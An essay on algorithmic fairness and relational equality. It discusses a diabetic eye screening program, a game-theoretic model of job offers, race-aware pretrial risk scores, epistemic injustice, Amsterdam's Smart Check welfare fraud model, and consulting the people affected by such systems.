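When a regulator calls an algorithm biased, it is demanding that somebody do something about it. Muralidharan and colleagues think that people who have power over others, or are trying to exert it, may make such a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise, they push others around instead of treating them as moral equals. A disagreement counts as reasonable only if both sides reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated to do what is right, so the rule would still allow some vaccine mandates. But even flawless reasoners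 might disagree about justice. Some might think it enough for everyone to reach a decent minimum, while libertarians might object only to shares that result from force, theft or deception.

The paper's main example is a program that detects diabetic eye disease. Trained staff find 90% of the cases that need a specialist. The program finds 97% of them in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. Everybody benefits, but the program creates a gap between the groups. An egalitarian would see at least one thing wrong with this gap, while someone who cares only about a decent minimum might see nothing wrong. If the program found only 89% in group M, all these theories would condemn using it on that group, because its members would get less than the normal standard of care.

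In a harder version, members of M are at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of those referred to specialists, partly because discrimination pushes them into insecure jobs and they can't afford time off for screening. For every 1,000 people now referred, the program would raise referrals of M's members from 73 to about 79 and referrals of everyone else from 927 to 1,030, so M's share would fall to 7.1%. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, say that bias exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. By that definition, the program seems biased.

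Muralidharan and colleagues reply that it may not be a clinic's job to correct discrimination at work. They compare the clinic to Taylor Swift, who benefits from prejudices about race, looks and sexuality. Her ticket sales may well increase unjust inequalities, but it is implausible that she does wrong by selling tickets. They would therefore call an algorithm biased against a group only if it were less accurate for that group, even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice condemned the resulting distribution, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users had shirked their responsibilities.

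This is a good argument against anyone who would withhold the eye program until the gap had closed. However, relational egalitarians can reply that the objection relies on their own principle, because the critics assume that people must treat one another as moral equals and that those with power owe others a justification they could accept. This is very close to what Anderson means by equality, so the critics can't dismiss her whole theory as one controversial doctrine among many. The critics also think it unreasonable to see nothing wrong with a program that rejects Black applicants who are as well qualified as white ones, partly because this is disrespectful. If disrespect counts against that program, it should also count against Kong's example of image software that labels Black people as gorillas.

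The demand for justification also applies to whoever runs the algorithm. The agency has much more power over Maureen than a claimants' association has over the agency. If it is authoritarian to impose a principle that others can reasonably reject, the agency can justify stopping Maureen's income on a 31% chance that it had overpaid her only with a principle she could not reasonably reject, and it is hard to think of one.

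The reply supports only part of Kong's argument, the demand that institutions justify themselves to people and don't demean them. It doesn't show that everyone whose software adds to structural inequality acts wrongly. A company whose translation program uses "he" for a doctor of unstated gender may add slightly to such inequality, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it wrongs anyone. On this view, campaigners may try to persuade the company to offer both pronouns, but may not force it to.

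## Relational equality applied to hiring and pretrial detention

Persuasion may be enough when a company's software does nothing worse than guess the wrong pronoun, but a single decision by an employer or a court can do a person much more harm. In *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, Fish and Stark (2022) use a small game-theoretic model to argue that a firm can treat a jobseeker as an inferior and still pass the usual tests of fairness.

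### A job offer as a game

Suppose Maureen applies for a cleaning job with regular shifts. She needs an income and the firm needs a cleaner, so each starts at −1. Her work would produce 3 units of value, and the firm offers her *w* of them in wages and benefits. If she accepts, she ends up with *w* − 1 and the firm with 2 − *w*. She breaks even at an offer of 1, and at 1.5 they each end up with 0.5. If she refuses, she takes whatever another employer would pay, and the firm pays whatever a replacement would cost.

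Suppose the going rate is really 1.5, both for Maureen and for any replacement. But Maureen has just gone six weeks without benefits, and both she and the firm believe that nobody else would pay her more than 0.8. The firm offers 0.8 and she accepts, which leaves her with −0.2 and the firm with 1.2. Denise cleans just as well, but she and the firm both believe that she could get 1.5 elsewhere, so the firm offers her 1.5.

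In an equilibrium, nobody expects to do better by acting differently. In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind, everybody is also right about what the others would do in every situation. Fish and Stark use a weaker kind, the *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which people only have to be right about what actually happens. Because Maureen accepts, neither she nor the firm finds out what another employer would have paid, so they don't correct their mistake. Fish and Stark prove that, given suitable beliefs, any offer from 0 to 3 can be part of such an equilibrium, whatever the market would really pay.

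Such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. If every firm thinks Maureen has no better option, they will all offer her 0.8, and she will have no better offer to take.

### Blatant unfairness

Fish and Stark define only "blatantly" unfair relations, not fair ones. An equilibrium is blatantly unfair to someone if that person's payoff is zero or less and another equilibrium would give both parties positive payoffs. Maureen's offer of 0.8 meets this definition because she and the firm would both have positive payoffs at 1.5. An offer of exactly 1 would also meet it, but an offer of 1.1 would not, even though Denise gets 1.5 for the same work.

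The definition applies because the firm left Maureen in need when the two could have reached a deal that was good for both. It doesn't depend on Denise's wage, and Maureen doesn't have to be worse off than somebody else, belong to a protected group or prove how well she cleans. Fish and Stark connect the definition with Anderson's requirement that equals justify their actions to each other.

The outcome is unfair partly because Maureen didn't know the going rate. If she had known it, she would have refused 0.8 and taken a job at 1.5, and there would have been little to complain about. A program that sets the firm's offers could produce 0.8 whether or not she knew the rate, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from its output.

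Yet the usual fairness metrics depend only on a program's output and on facts about the candidates. Suppose the firm's program offers 0 to everyone, all the candidates are equally productive, and they all believe they can do no better. Every candidate ends up at −1, and the firm gets 2 from each of them. The program passes all these tests:

| Test | What it requires | Why the program passes |
|---|---|---|
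| Statistical parity | Each group gets each offer equally often | There is only one offer |
| Equalised odds | Equally qualified people get each offer equally often, whatever their group | There is only one offer |
| Sufficiency | People who get the same offer are equally qualified, whatever their group | Everyone is equally productive |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar offers | Everyone gets the same offer |
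| Causal fairness | A person would get the same offer if they belonged to another group | The offer doesn't depend on group |
| No taste-based discrimination | The firm doesn't act on dislike of a group | The offer doesn't depend on group |
| No statistical discrimination | The firm doesn't exploit a real difference in average productivity | There is no such difference |

This proof uses a case in which everyone is treated equally badly, so it doesn't show that all the metrics would miss the contrast between Maureen and Denise. Group metrics could miss it if each group had the same proportion of people like Maureen and people like Denise. But a test of individual fairness would detect it, because the two women are equally able and get very different offers. The firm could then pass the test by cutting Denise's offer to 0.8.

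A distributive egalitarian who thinks everybody is owed a decent minimum would also object to these offers. Fish and Stark concede that maximizing the smaller share would require an even split. They expect the two approaches to diverge in more complicated settings, where people disagree about what each of them needs. So the model is a good argument against judging fairness only by comparing people, but a weaker one for relational equality.

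The model does help explain why bad offers last and what might end them. Fish and Stark are describing workers in fast food and package delivery, whose employers believe they have few alternatives. Publishing pay rates could be enough to correct that belief if it is wrong, but if it is right, the rates would only confirm it, and somebody would have to change the market, perhaps by making benefits reliable enough for Maureen to turn down a bad job. An agency that can stop her income for six weeks without warning weakens her bargaining position with every local employer.

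### Lenient risk scores for Black defendants

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant or keep them in jail until the trial, often with the help of a risk score. Defendants can't turn down one judge and try another. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang argues that courts that use such scores should apply them more leniently to Black defendants, by lowering their scores or raising their threshold for detention. Zhang doesn't defend the scores themselves and thinks abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer still.

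Zhang points out that most fairness metrics equalise some form of accuracy. But a program can be equally accurate for two groups and still do more injustice to one of them.

The most harmful errors can fall mainly on one group, which Zhang calls *concentrating injustice*. COMPAS was right about 60% of the time for both Black and white defendants, but its false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants. A false positive can jail someone who would not have reoffended, whereas a mistaken release may not harm the defendant. A concentrated risk also does harm before any error occurs, because people who know that a surveillance system is more likely to mistake them for criminals may stay away from places where they have every right to go.

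The other possibility, *compounding injustice*, is that the same error does more harm to people whom society has already treated unjustly. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20% of harmless defendants in two neighbourhoods. In one, few people are in jail, and a detained man's relatives can look after his children. In the other, the police have made arrests on every street for decades, and the uncle who would have taken the children is also in jail.

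| | Society is otherwise just | Society is already unjust to one group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Harm to individuals, but no injustice to a group | Compounded injustice |
| Higher false positive rate for that group | Concentrated injustice | Both, as Zhang thinks happened with COMPAS |

Equalising the false positive rates would remove only the concentrated injustice. For the remaining injustice, Zhang turns to the capabilities that Anderson thinks people need to live as equals. People need these capabilities as human beings, as participants in a system of cooperation and as citizens. Pretrial detention, which can last from 5 to 200 days, damages their capabilities in all three roles.

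Detainees face assault, disease, poor medical care and a higher risk of suicide, and their children suffer too. Researchers have found more mental illness in neighbourhoods with high incarceration rates, even among residents who have never been to jail.

Detention can make it harder for people to participate in cooperation, because they may lose their jobs and homes. Detainees plead guilty almost three times as fast as defendants who are free, probably in part because a plea can be the quickest way out of jail. The conviction then makes it harder to find work. When many adults move between a neighbourhood and jail, churches and local associations lose some of the people who tell others about jobs.

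Citizens detained before trial usually keep the legal right to vote, but they often can't get a registration form or a ballot. Detention also carries a stigma, even without a conviction. Zhang argues that jailing still more Black defendants strengthens the public association of Black people with crime, which makes it harder for other Black people to find jobs, homes and schools.

The argument depends on each additional detention doing more harm where many people are already in jail. That is plausible for harm to childcare and local associations. It is less obvious for stigma within the neighbourhood, since neighbours may think less badly of a man in jail if their own sons have been there. The findings about mental health are also hard to separate from the effects of poverty.

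### Accuracy and public safety

If Zhang is right, equal accuracy isn't sufficient for fairness, because it is compatible with both concentrated and compounded injustice. Zhang also argues that it isn't necessary, because scoring Black defendants more leniently would be fairer even though it would make predictions less accurate for them and leave predictions for white defendants unchanged.

The first half of that claim depends on the threshold. Suppose a court detains everyone with at least a 30% chance of a new arrest, then raises the threshold to 40% for Black defendants. If 100 Black defendants each have a 35% chance, the court was right about 35 of them when it treated them all as future offenders. It is right about 65 when it treats them all as safe to release, so its accuracy rises. Leniency reduces accuracy only for people who are more likely than not to be arrested again. Zhang's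 conclusion still holds, because accuracy would change for one group and not the other, and the reason for leniency doesn't depend on whether accuracy rises or falls.

Zhang would keep the policy even if courts knew exactly who would reoffend. They should still release some Black defendants who were going to commit minor crimes, because detaining them would do more to prevent people from living as equals. For the same reason, removing the effects of biased policing from the data wouldn't be enough.

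In the example, though, 35 of the people released are rearrested before trial. Zhang first replies that detention also endangers the public, only later. A 2013 study found that low-risk and moderate-risk defendants detained for even a few days went on to commit more crimes than similar defendants who were released. Green cites research that found no net effect on crime, because detention prevents some crime in the short run but leads to more later. So leniency may partly change when crimes happen rather than how many happen.

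Zhang also says that courts already give up some safety for other values, for example when they require the police to get a warrant before searching a home. Each community should decide democratically how much safety to give up for fairness. Relational equality itself sets one limit, because people who are afraid to leave the house can't take part in society as equals either. Zhang doubts that lenient scores would come near this limit. Most new offences before trial are non-violent, and in Washington, D.C., only 1% of released defendants were rearrested for a violent offence.

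That figure offers limited reassurance because it describes people whom judges had already chosen to release, whereas a lenient threshold would add people with higher scores. If their neighbours are mostly Black, most of the victims of their crimes will be too. A court could reduce this risk by limiting the leniency to defendants whose likely offences are minor, which would fit Zhang's reasoning better than lowering every score.

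### Like cases, the law and the label of inferiority

In a hypothetical case, two men have the same record and the same 35% chance of a new arrest, but the court releases one because he is Black and detains the other because he is white. Zhang accepts that this may look procedurally unjust but argues, as Anderson does in defending affirmative action, that treating like cases differently can be just in substance.

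One could also argue that the cases differ, since detaining the first man would do more damage to the people around him. But race is only a rough guide to this damage. The first man may live in a rich suburb, and the second on a street where half the families have somebody in jail. Zhang allows that the groups who should get leniency may vary between cities, depending on incarceration rates. A court could use the neighbourhood's incarceration rate directly, which would fit the argument about families and associations more closely but would not account for the stigma Black people face wherever they live.

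The white defendant still has a complaint, because on Anderson's view the court owes him a justification too. That his neighbourhood can spare him is a poor reason to jail him when he will probably do nothing wrong. This suggests raising the detention threshold for everyone before raising it further for some defendants.

Relational egalitarianism also poses a difficulty for Zhang. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Affirmative action and relational egalitarianism*, argues that if justice is about relating as equals, a rule that disadvantages one group isn't unjust just because it does so. Many unequal distributions are compatible with equal relations, and affirmative action that favoured a *privileged* group could even be right if it led people to treat one another as equals. So Zhang can't rely on the gap in detention rates alone. The case depends on how detention affects people's standing, and if lenient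 scores made white residents more contemptuous of their Black neighbours, that would count against the scores.

American law is a more immediate obstacle. Green warns that an explicitly higher threshold for Black defendants would often violate the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, thinks lawyers are wrong to assume that any use of race to prevent bias against Black people discriminates against white people. Some of the ways designers can take race into account are lawful without any special justification. For example, a designer might find that the police make most arrests for minor drug offences in Black neighbourhoods, and remove arrests for those offences from everyone's score. The designer would be taking race into account but applying the same rule to every defendant. Zhang's threshold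 depends on each defendant's race, so it would be much harder to defend in this way.

Lowering Black defendants' risk scores might insult the people it helps, even if it is lawful. Green describes what the legal scholar Martha Minow called the "dilemma of difference": treating everyone the same can preserve the effects of past injustice, but special treatment can stigmatise those who get it. People might take a lenient score to mean that Black defendants really are more dangerous and that the court is making allowances for them. That message would resemble the insulting letter from Anderson's State Equality Board.

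A court could better justify adjusting the scores by saying that it has jailed too many people from these neighbourhoods and that each further detention does more harm. The court would then be criticising itself and not the defendants. But a judge can't control how a newspaper reports the policy, or what a juror thinks after hearing that the defendant's score was adjusted.

### What the public thinks of such programs

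Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with people in the United States. In one, 598 participants read about a program that recommends candidates for job interviews, and in the other, 595 read about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some read that the program favoured historically marginalised groups, some that it favoured historically privileged groups, and some that it treated similar people equally whatever their group. A control group read nothing about how the program treated different groups. All participants then rated how fair and objective the program was and how much they trusted and supported it.

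Participants rated the equal-treatment program fairest. On a scale from 0 to 6, it scored 1.2 points above the affirmative program in hiring and 2 points above it in bail. In hiring, participants rated the affirmative program 0.9 points fairer than the one that favoured the privileged. In bail, those two differed by only about a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance.

In hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative program, while conservatives thought it about as unfair as the one that favoured the privileged. In bail, race mattered more, and non-white participants rated the affirmative program 0.8 points fairer than white participants did. Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals in the hiring case and racial minorities in the bail case rated affirmative programs as positively as equal treatment. Their estimates don't support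 this for fairness, since they imply that the most liberal participants still rated equal treatment about a point fairer than the affirmative program in hiring, and that non-white participants rated it about 1.4 points fairer in bail.

The experimenters also told some participants about past and present discrimination in hiring or bail, expecting this to increase support for affirmative programs, but it had no detectable effect. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) found in a hiring experiment with 716 people that similar information made people from advantaged groups more critical of discriminatory algorithms but made people from disadvantaged groups less critical of them. So explaining the background doesn't reliably persuade people.

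The disagreement may be partly about who has suffered injustice. When Lima and colleagues asked which groups were marginalised, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities, with liberals more likely to do so than conservatives. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than others to mention them. These differences fit the idea that people support help for those they see as victims, but they don't prove that one belief causes the other.

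The participants didn't hear Zhang's argument, and they weren't told that detention might do more harm in some neighbourhoods than in others. They read that the program "was found to be" favouring certain groups, which makes it sound like a fault, and the vignettes didn't name the groups. The results suggest that a court that introduced lenient scores without explanation would offend many people, including some of those it meant to help, but they don't show that people would reject such scores after hearing the case for them.

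### Changing what a high score leads to

Green would rather change the decision than adjust the score. Even with a perfect predictor, courts would detain more Black defendants than white ones if past injustice had left more Black people in circumstances that lead to crime. The predictor would satisfy the usual metrics, but detention would still punish people for the effects of that injustice.

Green's alternative, *substantive algorithmic fairness*, has three steps. Reformers first ask whether a gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. They then look for *relational* reforms, which narrow the gap before anyone reaches the court, and *structural* reforms, which reduce the harm that follows from a bad score. Finally, they ask whether an algorithm could help, and often it can't.

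For pretrial detention, the relational reforms include improving access to education, welfare and housing, which reduces crime, and repealing laws that criminalised minority groups' behaviour in order to control them. The structural reforms include detaining fewer people at any level of risk and giving high-risk defendants practical support. According to Green, several places have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in reoffending. Algorithms could help by finding people who are entitled to have old convictions cleared, or by directing support to those who need it most.

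Green calls this an "escape" from the conflict between fairness metrics. The metrics would still conflict after a structural reform, but the conflict would matter less. If a high score brought a defendant a caseworker and a place to live, a false positive would waste some money, and few people would mind if one group had more false positives than another.

The same approach applies to university admissions, where Green would improve the schools that disadvantaged students attend and create more ways to live comfortably without a degree. It would also suit the hiring game, because a secure income between jobs would let Maureen refuse her offer, while a metric could only show how the offer compares with other people's.

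The weakness of Green's plan is that judges can't carry out most of it. Better schools may reduce crime in fifteen years, but a judge with forty defendants has to decide what to do with each of them today. Green also admits that the three steps raise political disputes without settling them. Zhang's proposal only changes a number, so a court could adopt it much sooner if the law allowed.

There will also still be defendants whom hardly anyone would release with a caseworker, such as a man who has threatened to kill his former wife. The court still needs a threshold for them, and Zhang's argument gives little support for making it more lenient, because a defendant released by mistake could kill someone. The argument for leniency is strong for someone accused of shoplifting, but Green's reform would work better in that case. If the court stopped jailing people for shoplifting before trial,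 the Black man and the white man would both go home without anyone needing to know their race.

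## What the people classified know and what consulting them achieves

Zhang and Green use argument to work out what courts should do about defendants. Birhane would start with the defendants, because she thinks that people who bear an injustice are better placed to recognise it. This is called the *standpoint claim*, and people use it for views ranging from the idea that those affected should be asked because they may know something to the idea that they decide what counts as harm.

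### Two forms of the claim

In a 1986 essay, Collins described Black women who cooked and cleaned for white families as "outsiders within". They saw how the families behaved when there were no guests, but knew they would never belong. They noticed things that the families took for granted and that strangers never saw.

Harding applied a similar idea to research. Researchers who consider themselves neutral often get their questions from whoever pays them. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, quote her complaint that such research sides with "the welfare department instead of the people who were receiving welfare". A department wants to know why it overpays claimants, while a claimant whose hours vary wants to know why the form asks for her usual hours. Harding thinks that starting from the claimant's question makes research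 more objective, because it exposes assumptions that the department never noticed.

The weak form of the standpoint claim, that affected people hold evidence others lack, is hard to deny. Suppose Maureen takes an extra shift to replace her lost benefits, so her sister misses a hospital appointment. The agency knows that it stopped a payment, and the hospital knows that a patient didn't come, but only the sisters know that one led to the other. Such evidence can still mislead, since people misremember and generalise from their own case.

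The strong form of the claim is that affected people have authority over what counts as harm. Birhane comes close to this when she writes that people who suffer disproportionate harm "hold the epistemic authority to recognize injustice and harm".

Suppose the agency asks claimants whether it may treat irregular hours as a warning sign. Maureen objects. Colin, another claimant, says that cheats make life harder for everyone and that he would gladly answer a few more questions. Giving claimants as a group the authority to decide doesn't settle the question, because they disagree. They could vote, but losing the vote wouldn't show that Maureen was wrong about having been harmed.

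Birhane also concedes that algorithmic harms may be "invisible to designers and communities alike". *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, used five years of decisions to look for gaps between groups at each stage of recruitment. No jobseeker could find such gaps from his own rejections, and St Johns raised the same objection. If affected people had the last word on harm, a harm that none of them had noticed wouldn't count, which can't be what Birhane wants.

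Neither Collins nor Harding needs the strong form of standpoint theory. Collins thought every group's knowledge was partial, and declined to claim that Black women have the best standpoint. Harding thought researchers should start from marginal lives, but that this doesn't settle what they should conclude. She also thought being poor isn't enough to give people a standpoint. They have to achieve it, usually by comparing their experiences and working out together what explains them.

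A better argument for giving affected people authority is based on rights rather than knowledge. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows more about it. Similarly, people might have a right to decide about a system that governs their lives, whether or not they understand it best.

### Fricker on being disbelieved

Evidence is of little use if nobody believes the person who has it. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when a society lacks the concepts someone needs to make sense of her experience.

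One of Fricker's examples of the second kind is Carmita Wood, who left her office job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept touching her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She couldn't find the words and gave "personal" reasons, and her claim failed. A group of women who met to discuss her case found that they had all had similar experiences, and they came up with the term "sexual harassment".

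Wood's story supports Harding's version of the standpoint claim and counts against the strong form. She knew something was badly wrong, but she could say what it was only after the women had compared their experiences. Maureen is in a similar position if nobody tells her about the score, because she will probably blame bad luck or a spiteful official.

Testimonial injustice could occur when Maureen finally explains her shifts to the official. His screen shows a score of 0.31, which means the agency probably paid her correctly. If he starts by assuming that she is lying, he gives her less credit than the score supports. By Fricker's definition, this is testimonial injustice only if he is prejudiced against people like her. Simply misreading the number would be an innocent mistake, though Maureen may not notice the difference.

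Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to put figures on such wrongs. They define a deficit as the gap between an ideal condition *I\** and the actual one *I*:

$$\Delta_I = |I^* - I|$$

For testimonial injustice, *I\** is a speaker's reliability and *I* is the credibility she gets. If 95% of what Maureen tells the agency is true and officials treat her as if the figure were 60%, her deficit is 0.35. For hermeneutical injustice, the formula compares the concepts available in principle with those a person can actually use. Quaresmini and colleagues use inequality indices from economics to measure how credibility and similar goods are spread across people and how that spread changes over time. They demonstrate the method on a simulated recommender system whose suggestions shape users' opinions.

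The method could reveal unfairness that error rates miss, such as officials believing explanations from Group B more readily than equally true ones from Group A. But it requires knowing how reliable claimants are, and the agency's records cover mainly people its staff already doubted. Hermeneutical injustice is even harder to measure. An auditor in 1970 would have found no gap between Wood's concepts and the available ones, because nobody had the concept she needed.

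An inequality index also misses credibility deficits that everyone shares equally. If officials treated every claimant as 60% reliable, credibility would be perfectly equal, and an auditor would have to look at the deficits themselves to see anything wrong. Quaresmini and colleagues call their approach a deliberate simplification and accept that the wrong lies primarily in how people treat someone as a knower.

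### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam asked welfare recipients about an algorithm before using it on anyone. With the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in the news, the city wanted to show that it could detect incorrect applications fairly. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

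Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. From 2019, the city developed a model called Smart Check to take over the initial screening from caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

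The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and how many addresses they had on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact adds to a score. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, an employee would check each flag before any investigation, and another would make the final decision.

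For its fairness metric, the city chose the number of wrongly flagged people in a group as a share of *everyone* in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of a test on about a year of real applications, which had no consequences for the applicants:

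| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of correct applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first two metrics but against Dutch applicants on the third, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

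The team tried to correct the bias by *reweighting* the old records, making some count more than others in training. Among applicants who had made real errors, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applicants who had made none, it did the reverse. This weakened the association between a non-Western background and errors in the training data. On the test data, reweighting almost closed the gap on the city's chosen metric.

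The city then ran a live pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction.

| Who or what did the screening | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch nationals; people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often as those with a Western one); men |
| Reweighted model on test data | Full-time parents, by a wider margin than before |
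| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch nationals; women (22% more often than men) |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training records had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain the new bias. Some of the 22% gap may be due to chance, because a pilot of this size would wrongly flag only a modest number of people.

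Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, gives a more favorable account. There, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produce fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version is better supported because they obtained the model and had the city run their own tests on its data. In both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

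### What the welfare recipients said

The city had first presented the plan in late 2021 to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found Women on Welfare in the 1970s, wanted to know whether the model would help or harm her.

In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop. It objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the plan was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model would process every applicant's data to find them. The city could answer that caseworkers already read every application, and that the model also looked for honest mistakes.

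The team removed age and some other variables, and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the council would never have supported the idea because there was "too much emotion in that group". There may have been, but Fricker's theory should make us suspicious of this kind of remark, because it attributes an objection to the emotional state of the people making it. The point about the 3% is arithmetic, and it needs an answer whether or not the person making it is upset.

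The members predicted that the model would discriminate, and the tests confirmed this. They hadn't predicted the direction of the bias, and could hardly have done so, since it reversed between the test and the pilot. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she replied that the council had always said it was there. But the city needed statistics to discover that caseworkers were wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others, which few people would have guessed.

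The city admitted that its analysis of bias had not looked at whether applicants had children. Somebody who had spent decades with single mothers on welfare might well have told the team to check. The best way to combine the two kinds of knowledge seems to be for claimants to suggest where to look and for statisticians to test whether they are right.

If the Participation Council had been able to veto the project, it would have ended in March 2022, before the first test in May and well before any live applicant got a score. The city would have saved money, but it might never have learned about its caseworkers' bias. The city has since gone back to those caseworkers, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision". By June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases several times.

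### The child-welfare workshops

Amsterdam consulted people about a model it had already decided to build. Stapleton and colleagues studied programs that help American child welfare agencies decide which families to investigate. They worked independently of the agencies and asked whether such programs should exist at all.

Thirty-five people took part in seven online workshops. Fourteen were parents with personal experience of the system, and 20 worked for an agency or had training in child social work, with some people in both groups. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Two workshops were for parents only, so that they could speak without a caseworker present. Each workshop began with a ten-minute explanation of the models, followed by an hour's discussion of the models and of an ideal system. Each participant then wrote down at least four ideas for changing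 the models or the agencies.

Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six didn't trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did.

Most valuably, participants offered a new way to read the data. A model may treat six earlier cases on a family's file as a sign of bad parents. One participant, a former foster child who now runs a private agency, said they show that the system failed to help six times: "It's measuring the system." A statistician could test this by checking whether the number of past cases depends more on the family or on the office that handled it. Given this reading, participants wanted to use the records to evaluate agencies, foster homes and the people who report families. Others proposed a tool to tell teachers and others legally required to report suspected abuse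 when *not* to report a family, and where to send the family for help instead.

Participants also explained why the records are incomplete. After one mother called a domestic violence helpline, an agency investigated her and removed her child. Another parent said that people hide their struggles because asking for help is dangerous. Families who are too frightened to ask for help will therefore look untroubled in the data. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls it *testimonial smothering* when speakers hold back because they expect a hostile hearing.

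The participants disagreed about remedies. Some wanted models to direct childcare, housing or money to families, but others feared that this would put more families under surveillance. An administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need", while others didn't want any label. One participant, who licensed services for a state agency, thought a model with the right data could reduce caseworkers' bias until larger reforms arrived. Others wanted to abolish the child welfare system.

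Stapleton and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and an organisation for affected parents, so the survey doesn't show what affected people in general think. They acknowledge that they had few former foster children or adoptees, and they excluded everyone under 18. These gaps matter because a needless investigation harms the whole family, while a missed case of abuse harms a child, and hardly anyone in the workshops could speak from that experience. The advice to start with those most affected is therefore poor guidance if parents and children are both badly affected in opposite ways.

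In a later study, Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues (2023) used comic strips to explain a model that ranks homeless people for scarce housing. Homeless people and front-line workers with no training in AI criticised specific choices, including what the model predicted and which data it used. People's lack of technical knowledge is therefore a weak reason for not consulting them.

### The CARE principles

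In all these cases, others were free to ignore the advice. The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance instead give the decision to the community. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of Indigenous researchers and data specialists, published them in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what the donors understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The university's governing board settled the tribe's claims in 2010 by paying $700,000 and returning the samples. Better consent forms would have protected the donors, but a finding about inbreeding also affects members who never gave blood. Under the CARE principles, the tribe would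 have the authority to allow or refuse each new use.

This authority comes from the right of Indigenous peoples to govern themselves, which the United Nations recognised in a 2007 declaration, so it doesn't depend on the strong standpoint claim. A tribal government might misjudge what a study would reveal and still have the right to refuse it, just as a patient who misjudges an operation can still turn it down.

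Benefit claimants are in a different position. They have no government of their own, and people join and leave the group every month. Taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in finding overpayments, and a claimants' panel that could veto any check might block some good ones.

A narrower power would be easier to defend, such as a veto over new uses of information that claimants had supplied for another purpose. With it, the panel could have refused to let the agency use Maureen's reported hours to look for fraud. Several participants in Stapleton and colleagues' study wanted strict rules against this kind of reuse.

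### Consultation as decoration

Mona Sloane and colleagues warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling data, often for little or no pay. Consultation is usually brief and leaves the organisation in charge. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which the people affected share power.

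In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and six co-authors write that developers often seek participation just to make a product work better. They give Te Hiku Media as a better example. This Māori broadcaster collected recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language and kept control of them when outside companies showed interest.

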